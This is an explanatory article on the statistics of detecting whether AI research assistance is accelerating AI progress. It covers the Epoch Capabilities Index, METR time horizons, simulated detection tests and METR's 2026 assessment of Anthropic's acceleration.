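# Detecting feedback-driven acceleration in short, saturating AI benchmark records

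## The benchmark record and the question put to it

Feedback-driven acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress that comes from AI systems speeding up AI research. AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments. If that help is large enough, capability should grow faster than it did when people did the work alone. The most direct evidence is inside the companies, and little of it is made public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, redacted a majority of the evidence that outside evaluators at the nonprofit METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anyone can inspect the public record of benchmark scores, but it covers only a few years and is noisy. How large an acceleration would have to be to show up in such a record is a statistical question that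 can be studied without first deciding whether the acceleration is happening.

### The feedback loop

A developer can improve its models by training them with more computing power ("compute") or by finding methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a feedback loop that works through better methods. Researchers find these methods by proposing ideas and testing them in experiments. Once AI systems do part of that work, the developer has more research labour than its staff alone could supply, so it finds better methods sooner. It then trains a better model, which supplies still more research labour.

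Progress alone is not evidence of this loop. Models improved every year before AI contributed much to research, because companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips. New ideas also became harder to find as researchers used up the easy ones. In Cotra's account, the growth in staff and compute roughly made up for this, and capability rose at a steady rate. AI labour adds to that growth, so if the loop is operating, the rate should rise, and perhaps keep rising as the models improve. On a graph of capability against time, this would appear as an upward bend in a previously straight line.

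The bend may be small even if AI helps researchers a lot. They need compute to test their ideas, and extra labour does not give them more of it. In a simple model that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of discovery takes about four times the labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

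A bend can also have other causes, such as a jump in spending on chips or a new way of training. As Cotra describes Anthropic's policy, its threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Benchmark scores are much more useful for testing the first condition than the second.

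### Benchmarks and record-setting releases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where a model can guess, and 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The ceiling is 100%, or somewhat lower if some of the official answers are wrong. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better, and that the far later o1 and o3 would both score near the ceiling on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. A benchmark separates models only while their scores lie between the floor and the ceiling, and that period is short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the usual time to saturation at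 one to three years.

The measured pace of progress also depends on which models a study counts. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, released in March 2026, scores lower on Epoch's combined index than GPT-5, released in August 2025. An average over all releases would partly reflect such product decisions rather than advances in AI. Most studies therefore use record-setting releases, the models that score higher than every model released before them.

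The drawback is a very small sample. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting releases from September 2024 to June 2026, compared with more than a hundred other models. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but a few more releases do not change the sample's order of magnitude.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

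The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the short life of single benchmarks by joining many of them into one scale. Ho and colleagues' method rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. C is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores climb as capability passes that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

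The equation shows why a single benchmark is a poor way to detect acceleration. Suppose capability rises by exactly 14 points every year. Scores on ARC-AGI could then go from near 0% to 5%, 50%, 95% and almost 100% in successive years, with yearly gains of about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percentage points. Anyone who watched only the score would see a burst and then a stall, even though capability rose at a constant rate.

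The method can compare two models that never took the same test by using a third that took both. Suppose an old and a new benchmark each have a slope of 0.1. Model X took only the old one and scored 50%, Model Z took only the new one and scored 73%, and Model Y took both, scoring 88% on the old and 27% on the new. On the old benchmark, X's score puts it exactly at the difficulty and Y's puts it 20 points above, so Y is 20 points more capable than X. On the new benchmark, Y is 10 points below the difficulty and Z is 10 points above it, so Z is 20 points ahead of Y and therefore 40 ahead of X. The equation also predicts that Z would have scored about 98% on the old benchmark and X about 5% on the new one, though neither score would have been very informative.

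In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This takes many models. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairs. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives an uncertainty range for nearly every model's score. The estimation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't impose any straight trend that appears in the results. It does assume that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues grant that this is false, and find for instance that Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

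The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice does not affect whether progress appears to accelerate, because stretching the whole scale multiplies the slopes before and after a given date by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Stretching one part of the scale more than another would change the ratio.

### The time horizon

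METR's series reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. The agent usually succeeds on short tasks and usually fails on long ones, so METR fits a smooth, downward-sloping curve of success against task length and reads off the length at which it crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent takes, which is typically several times less than a person would need.

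Researchers plot the logarithm of the time horizon because the horizon has grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up since 2024. On an ordinary axis, steady doubling looks like acceleration because the curve keeps getting steeper. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling has the same height, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Steady doubling is therefore a straight line, and a bend means that the doubling time has changed.

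Taking the logarithm also brings the two series into rough agreement. When Epoch launched the ECI, it estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. METR's original tasks have since become too short for the best models. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

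### What a test can find and what it can miss

The acceleration ratio is the rate of progress after a given date divided by the rate before it. If the doubling time of the time horizon falls from seven months to four, the ratio is 7/4, or 1.75x.

Faster research raises this ratio less than proportionally, because better methods account for only part of the growth in capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. Doubling the pace at which researchers find methods would then raise the total to 0.85 units a year, a ratio of about 1.5x. Their estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the ratio could be between 1.2x and 1.9x. A useful test should therefore detect ratios well below 2x.

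Whether a benchmark record can reveal acceleration depends on the amount of data and the noise. Suppose a parent pencils a child's height on a door frame once a year and wants to know whether a growth spurt has begun. The child has been growing 6 cm a year. Posture, shoes and the pencil give each mark an error with a standard deviation of about 1 cm. With three marks, the parent can compare growth in the second year with growth in the first. The middle mark's error counts twice because that mark ends the first year and starts the second, so the error in the difference between the years has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 cm. The parent decides to announce a spurt if the child grows over 4 cm more in the second year than in the first.

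If the errors follow the usual bell curve, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when there is no spurt, which is its false positive rate. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a real spurt of a stated size. If the child's growth rises to 9 cm a year, a ratio of 1.5x, the power is only about 34%. If it rises to 12 cm a year, the power is about 80%. The minimum detectable acceleration is the smallest ratio that a given record and test would detect with 80% power, so for this door frame it is about 2x.

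If the parent lowered the threshold to 2 cm, the rule would catch about two thirds of the 1.5x spurts, but it would also flag a spurt about 21% of the time when nothing had changed. To catch more spurts with fewer false alarms, the parent needs more marks, or more carefully made ones.

Now suppose the marks show growth of 6 cm in the first year and 7 cm in the second. The parent has not found a spurt, but needs a confidence interval to tell whether one can be ruled out. This is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions, a stated share of such ranges would contain the true value. Here the 90% interval for the change in yearly growth runs from a slowdown of about 3 cm to a gain of about 5 cm. It includes both no change and a gain of 3 cm, which would be a 1.5x spurt, so the parent can't rule out either. It excludes a gain of 6 cm, so the parent can fairly say that growth has not doubled.

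The same goes for benchmark trends. A finding of no significant acceleration excludes a doubling only if the upper end of the interval for the ratio is below 2x. When releases are few and noisy, the interval can easily contain both 1x and 2x, and the finding is then compatible with either no feedback or a great deal of it. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5, the last record-setting release in its list, a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the uncertainty in that score is equivalent to about three months of progress in either direction at the recent pace.

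Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this record. Ho and colleagues hold that a combined index can catch an acceleration quickly, since in their simulations it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. Others think the effect of feedback is already visible, and Cotra cites METR's finding that capability at Anthropic grew about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. A third view is that the pace changed in 2024, at about the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, and that progress has been steady since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports this view. The fourth view is that the scales cannot be used to answer the question at all. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argues that it is circular to assume that the logarithm of task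 length is the natural measure of competence and then find that competence grows in a straight line.

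## The view that a combined index can reveal acceleration within months

Nobody knows the true history of AI capability, so the real benchmark record can't show how well a method detects acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore made artificial records. They chose when progress would speed up and by how much, generated the scores models would have got, and checked whether their index detected the change. In a summary for general readers, they say that it reliably detects a doubling in the rate of progress, and suggest that this could give the world an early warning.

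The summary leaves out the false positive rate, which averages 38% in the paper, so an alarm from this method is weak evidence of acceleration. The speed of detection is believable for a record as dense as the simulated one, but there is less data on real frontier models.

### How the simulation works

In each artificial record, capability rises along a straight line until a break date, for instance the start of 2027, and along a steeper line afterwards. If r is the yearly pace, N the acceleration ratio and b the break date, capability at time t is:

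- before the break: C₀ + r·t
- after the break: C₀ + r·b + N·r·(t − b)

Ho and colleagues based the simulated pace on the 0.55 units a year they had measured at the real frontier, although the example settings in their appendix, a rise of 3.5 units between 2020 and 2030, give 0.35 units a year. The simulation assumes that people keep raising benchmark difficulty at the same pace after the models start improving faster.

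The example record has about 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Each model has a random release date and a small random error in its capability, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the index's S-shaped equation turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. The simulation drops scores below 5% or above 95% because they are uninformative.

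Ho and colleagues then estimate capabilities from the remaining scores without using the true values, as they would for real models. They fit a line with one bend to the frontier models, estimating both the date of the bend and the slope on either side. They count an acceleration as detected if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

### How quickly it detects a change

At baseline noise, with every model accelerating, the method detected a 2x acceleration two to three months after the break. This timing is plausible given the size of the noise. If a trend of 0.55 units a year doubles, a model released one month after the break is about 0.05 units above the old trend, which is no more than the noise. After three months the gap is 0.14 units, nearly three times the noise.

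Noise had the largest effect on detection time. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. Regression theory predicts almost the same figure. If models arrive at a steady rate, the error in a fitted slope is proportional to σ/T^(3/2), where σ is the noise and T is the time since the break. The error shrinks with time because a longer period contains more models and because an error of a given size tilts a long line less than a short one. With eight times the noise, an equally precise slope therefore takes 8^(2/3), or 4, times as long.

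Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, as might happen if a few companies pulled ahead of the rest. The difference is probably modest because the accelerating models soon become the frontier, and the fit concentrates on the frontier.

The size of the acceleration barely affected how long it took to detect, which surprised Ho and colleagues. By the same theory, a 4x acceleration should take only about half as long to detect as a 2x one, because it opens a gap above the old trend three times as fast. The rule for declaring a detection may explain the discrepancy.

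### Why a threshold on the ratio is not a significance test

In a significance test, the analyst works out how large a ratio noise alone would produce in a record of the same length and density, then sets the threshold high enough to keep false positives rare. Ho and colleagues skip that step and require the same ratio whether the later slope is estimated from three models or three hundred.

Suppose the rate of progress hasn't changed, so the true ratio is 1x, and the threshold is 2x, the value that Ho and colleagues apply to the real record. If the error in the estimated ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5, noise alone will push the estimate above the threshold about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, that happens about 16% of the time. If the rate really has doubled, the estimate will land above 2x only about half the time, however much data there is. A fixed threshold of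 2x is therefore too low when data are scarce and higher than it needs to be when data are plentiful.

The estimate is least reliable just after a suspected break, when only a few releases determine the new slope. An analyst who refits the line after every release and stops at the first ratio above 2x will often stop early because of a random swing, whether the true ratio is 4x, 2x or 1x. If the simulation counted detections this way, that would help explain why the size of the acceleration had little effect and why there were so many false positives.

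Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent checks with a 5% false positive rate each would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Monthly checks of a growing record are far from independent, because each reuses most of the same data, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 5%.

Letting the fit choose the date of the bend also makes false alarms more likely, because a noisy record nearly always contains some date after which models happen to improve faster. The chosen date can also determine whether the test reports acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes how Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model of April 2026 that scored well above trend on the company's own version of the index (AECI). The ratio was 1.86x with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28x with the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, so a 2x threshold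 would have raised an alarm only in the second case.

### How far to trust an alarm

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated records with no acceleration. The false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the observation period.

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how likely acceleration was beforehand. Suppose that chance was 20% and the method catches 90% of real accelerations. The 90% is assumed because Ho and colleagues report how soon the method detects an acceleration, not its statistical power. Out of 100 such records, 20 would contain an acceleration. The method would flag 18 of them, along with about 30 of the other 80 by mistake, so only 18 of about 48 alarms, or about 37%, would be correct.

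The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates. The 5% rate is the usual standard for a significance test, and the others are the lowest, average and highest rates in the simulations.

| False positive rate | Chance of a real acceleration after an alarm | Chance of a real acceleration after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

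At the average rate, an alarm raises the chance of acceleration from 20% to 37%, and no alarm lowers it to 4%. The method would then be more useful for reassurance than for warning. But the reassurance depends heavily on the assumed power. If the method caught only half of real accelerations, no alarm would lower the chance only to 17%.

Ho and colleagues call the method a monitoring tool that can flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and say it needs support from other evidence. An alarm that is right 37% of the time can be useful for that purpose, because investigating a false alarm does little harm compared with missing a real acceleration. But it would be a poor basis for announcing that AI had begun to speed up its own development, especially since even a correct alarm does not identify the cause.

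### The result on the real record

Ho and colleagues ran the method on real frontier models released from 2023 to November 2025 and estimated a bend in April 2024. The pace rose from 0.352 units a year before the bend to 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95x. This is just under the method's 2x threshold, so it did not count as a detection. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the bend moved to mid-2024 and the ratio fell to 1.7x.

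The data ran for about nineteen months beyond the bend, and the method needed only two or three months in the simulations, so a lack of time does not explain the absence of an alarm. A threshold of 1.9x instead of 2x would have produced one, and there is no statistical reason to prefer 2x.

Epoch AI later fitted a similar bent line to its index and estimated that the later pace was 1.85x the earlier one, with a 90% interval from 1.3x to 3.1x. Only 17 of the 149 models in that analysis were on the frontier. The interval excludes 1x, which supports the view that the pace changed, but it is wide enough to include both a modest acceleration and a tripling. Epoch also compared the bent line with a straight one, using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises additional parameters. The bent line scored better in 90% of the resampled records.

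The bend was identified in hindsight. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, five months after the bend, and it only slightly underestimated the following year's models. Someone watching the frontier at the time would have had little reason to give up the old trend.

Simply dividing the later pace of improvement by the earlier one would not have helped either. On Epoch AI's current scale, the record rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then to 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The second pace is about 34 times the first, almost entirely because the first gain was only 0.3 points. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score alone is 9 points wide, much wider than either gain.

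### How closely the simulation resembles the frontier

The simulation has a realistic number of models, 60 a year. Epoch AI reports index scores for 264 models since 2023, or roughly 70 a year. But every simulated model lies within a few months' progress of the trend, whereas many real ones are the weaker models that companies release alongside their best. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, scores 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap of more than a year's progress at the recent pace.

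The simulated frontier therefore has more frequent records than the real one. A rough calculation from the example settings gives between 11 and 16 record-setting releases a year before the break, depending on whether capability rises by 0.35 or 0.55 units a year, and more after it. The real frontier has had about seven a year since September 2024, so two to three months of real data contain one or two on average, and sometimes none. For example, by mid-August 2026 no model in Epoch's list had beaten the record Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June. The simulated detection times do not carry over directly to real data, and a separate calculation is needed to determine how much acceleration so few releases can reveal.

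The amount of noise at the frontier is about right. An error of 0.05 units on Ho and colleagues' original scale corresponds to about 1.2 points on the current index, and the 13 record-setting releases since September 2024 scatter around their straight trend by almost exactly that much. The distribution of the noise is less certain. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of whether the errors in their real data followed a bell curve, and three rejected it. Occasional large errors would matter, because one exceptional model can bend a trend line fitted to only a few models.

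Errors shared by many models would matter more than independent ones. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks on which leading AI companies had reported results with estimates from benchmarks on which they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies report. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the pace of progress doubled, it would take two to three months to produce a gap that large. If companies began tuning their newest models more heavily to such tests, the index could bend upward without any change in general capability. The simulation cannot show how often this would cause a false alarm, because it gives each model its own independent error.

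A sudden break is also the easiest kind of acceleration to detect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their public summary that a real acceleration might be more continuous, and feedback from AI research would probably build up as companies used their models for more of the work. If the pace rose steadily from 1x to 2x over a year, the gap would take about eight and a half months to reach 0.14 units, compared with three months after a sudden doubling.

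The write-up leaves some doubt about the detection times. The printed formula for capability includes noise only before the break. That may be a misprint, but if the simulations used it, the accelerated models would have followed their trend more closely than real models do. The main text also gives results for accelerations of 2x, 4x and 8x, but the appendix lists 2.5x and 5x.

### Tests with fewer false alarms

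Ho and colleagues describe their detection rule as ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing could make it more reliable. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks. In the classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the analyst specifies two possibilities in advance, here the old trend and an accelerated one. After each release, the analyst updates the ratio of how probable the data are under each. For a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 90%, the analyst declares acceleration once the evidence favours it by about 18 to 1, and rejects it once the evidence favours the old trend by about 9.5 to 1. Otherwise the analyst waits for another release.

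The 5% false-alarm rate covers the whole monitoring period, however many checks it includes. With a 20% prior chance of acceleration, an alarm from such a test would be right 82% of the time instead of 37%. The stricter standard usually delays detection, and the unknown break date delays it further because the test has to allow for a change at any time. Detecting acceleration within the advertised two to three months would therefore be difficult.

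Epoch AI has since tried an approach without a ratio threshold. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of a record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compares how well each predicts later models. It then adds one observation to the early part and repeats the process. A curve with a spurious bend can fit past data very well but will usually predict later data badly.

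Three of the four measures Epoch examined favoured an acceleration over a single straight line. Several kinds of accelerating curve predicted about equally well, so the comparison could not determine how fast progress was growing. Companies that release models more often can appear to be progressing faster, so Epoch also ran a version that fills in the days between releases with a straight line, and the main results held up. The comparison relies chiefly on prediction errors over the six months after each cut-off, so it is better suited to confirming an acceleration than to giving early warning of one.

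## The view that feedback-driven acceleration already shows in the record

Epoch AI's comparison of curves suggests that progress has sped up, but public scores contain almost no information about the cause. METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026, is the main support for the view that AI is already measurably speeding up AI progress. It combined benchmark scores with internal records and interviews. METR's published figures make a good case that Anthropic's pace rose after October 2025, though the size of the rise is uncertain. The case that AI caused most of the rise depends largely on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish.

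### What METR measured

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them.

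The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers models the company never released. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
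| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the same 1.4x and the same range across analysis choices. In plainer terms, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic had made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

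The overall judgement of about 2x draws on AECI and other evidence, including internal measures that readers cannot see. Most, but not all, of the METR team shared it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so some of them were probably not looking for one.

The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work. An AI system might become much better at running a clearly described experiment without becoming much better at choosing which experiment to run.

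### Why the 1.9x figure has two ranges

The interval from 1.5x to 2.8x allows for error in each model's score, but not for the possibility that METR chose the wrong models for the fit or the wrong method of turning scores into capability. When METR estimated the ratio again under different assumptions, it got values between 1.1x and 2.9x. One important assumption concerned how task difficulty varies within a benchmark.

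An example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a model's score rises from 90% to 95%. The ECI's equation, which implies a particular mix of easy, medium and hard tasks, converts this into a gain of about 7.5 points of capability. If task difficulties followed a bell curve instead, with the middle half of the tasks spread over the same range, the gain would be about 6 points. If a larger share of the tasks were extremely hard (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), it would be about 10 points. For a rise from 50% to 60%, all three assumptions give a gain of about 4 points.

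The choice therefore matters most near the ceiling, where the newest models have the most scores. Changing the assumption can steepen or flatten the recent trend while barely affecting the older one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In METR's later study of public models, Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

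More releases would narrow the confidence interval, but not necessarily the range across analysis choices. Narrowing that range would require evidence about which assumptions are correct, and Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range, 1.1x to 2.9x, is not a 95% confidence interval, because METR did not attach a probability to it.

Each alternative estimate also has statistical error. If the interval around the lowest estimate, 1.1x, were proportional to the main one, it would run from about 0.9x to 1.6x, which includes an unchanged pace but excludes a doubling. The interval around the 2.9x estimate would run from about 2.3x to 4.3x, implying that the pace had more than doubled. The total uncertainty is therefore greater than either range alone, though most of it lies above 1x.

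The drop to 1.4x when METR included other developers' models is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations possible. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. In that case, their scores are less reliable than Anthropic's, and 1.4x could be too low for Anthropic.

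### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

Early in 2026 Anthropic was mainly asking whether its models could replace researchers. In its February risk report, it argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion in a May 2026 review but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a large acceleration could come well before full automation.

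By April, Anthropic was measuring the slope of AECI. Its two ratios for Claude Mythos Preview were 1.86x and 4.28x, and the higher one depends almost entirely on that one new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) attributed the bend to advances by human researchers rather than to AI. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also warned that it had too few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

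The August risk report gave AI a larger role. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below 2x. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

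METR told Associated Press reporters and other readers that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers, but this judgment concerns replacing people rather than the pace of progress. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) that its internal measures did not show a sustained 2x acceleration attributable to AI. Mowshowitz puts the estimate in that document at 1.5x or more. He gives about 1.7x for the system card of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released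 on 7 October (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026).

METR's 1.9x followed a month later. The sequence from 1.5x to 1.7x to 1.9x doesn't establish that the pace is still rising, because all three figures lie within METR's 95% interval and each estimate reuses most of the data behind the one before. The figures also don't all measure the same thing, since the slope ratios describe benchmark progress, whereas Anthropic's September statement concerned only the acceleration attributable to AI.

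### One jump or a steeper line

According to Mowshowitz, the rise from 1.7x to 1.9x came from adding recent internal models. These models affected the shape of the trend more. Someone who looks only at public models can argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. A one-time gain is a reasonable guess because the Mythos models belong to a larger class than Opus, Anthropic's earlier flagship line.

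Suppose capability had been rising by 15 points a year, and a model released six months after the suspected break scores 7.5 points above the old trend. The pace may have doubled, or capability may have jumped once by 7.5 points, and one model is not enough to tell which. A model released six months later would score 15 points above the old trend if the pace had doubled, but still only 7.5 points above it after a single jump. Later models can therefore distinguish the two explanations, and in October 2026 Anthropic had some that the public did not.

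METR found that these newer models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. It could place them on the same timeline as released models because it knew when each became available to most Anthropic employees. But outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so they have to take the scores and dates on trust.

METR published its AECI chart, and dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw it with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. In one version, capability jumps at Mythos and then rises at 1.63x the earlier pace. A second version delays the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, because researchers need time to put a new model to use, and capability then rises at 1.69x the earlier pace.

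These refits lower METR's estimate but still show acceleration. A fitted line that can bend but not jump can account for Mythos's lead only through a steeper slope, which tends to raise the ratio. Allowing a jump makes the line more flexible, so a close fit is weaker evidence for the model, and dprkay provides charts but no formal comparison of the two models. Both refitted ratios are also within METR's interval. The refits are good evidence that the chart alone cannot distinguish a pace of about 1.6x from one of 1.9x, but weak evidence for preferring the lower figure.

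The chart has fewer independent observations than points. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, in which case the pair provides little more information about a trend than a single point would.

The choice of model family also affects the trend. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent trend rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. Smaller models cannot keep gaining on larger ones at that rate for long without overtaking them. The faster rise may be because Anthropic trains the newer Opus models partly on Mythos's outputs, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. After looking at all these versions, dprkay guesses that the pace is now about 2x but was nearer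 1.5x for much of 2026.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, a judgement it describes as highly uncertain. It thinks factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025, when the trend began to steepen. On this account, other factors helped raise the pace, and AI is now the main factor sustaining it. AECI cannot confirm this change in causes, because the line would have the same slope whichever cause was responsible.

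METR is most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the steeper trend, because it found that Anthropic had not begun to increase its training compute faster than before. If compute kept contributing at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole frontier, an overall ratio of 1.9x would require methods to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before.

The finding still allows for a jump. A company can follow a steady compute trend on average while giving one model an unusually large share and the next an unusually small one. dprkay first read METR's statement as an argument against a jump, then concluded that it might refer only to the slope. Compute for experiments is separate from compute for training. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

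Hiring is another possible cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, two mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher did describe a plausible way for AI to help, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

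In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, staff also said that the best internal model made them on average about 12 times faster at their own work. That number is more consistent with a 2x acceleration than it looks. In Cotra's simple model, 12 times the labour speeds up the discovery of methods by √12, or about 3.5 times. If methods account for 0.3 of the usual 0.55 units of yearly progress, the total pace rises to about 2.3x. But METR treated the poll as very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

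A change in training could have caused the acceleration without any help from AI. In a November 2026 addition to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that Anthropic's break in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary ECI and resembles one in OpenAI's models in 2024. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit a year later from training reasoning models. This objection is strong for the start of the acceleration, where METR already allows for causes other than AI. It is weaker for October 2026, but Anthropic redacted the evidence that led METR to think AI had become the main cause.

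Recent data from OpenAI fit less easily with that explanation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. The figures measure log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

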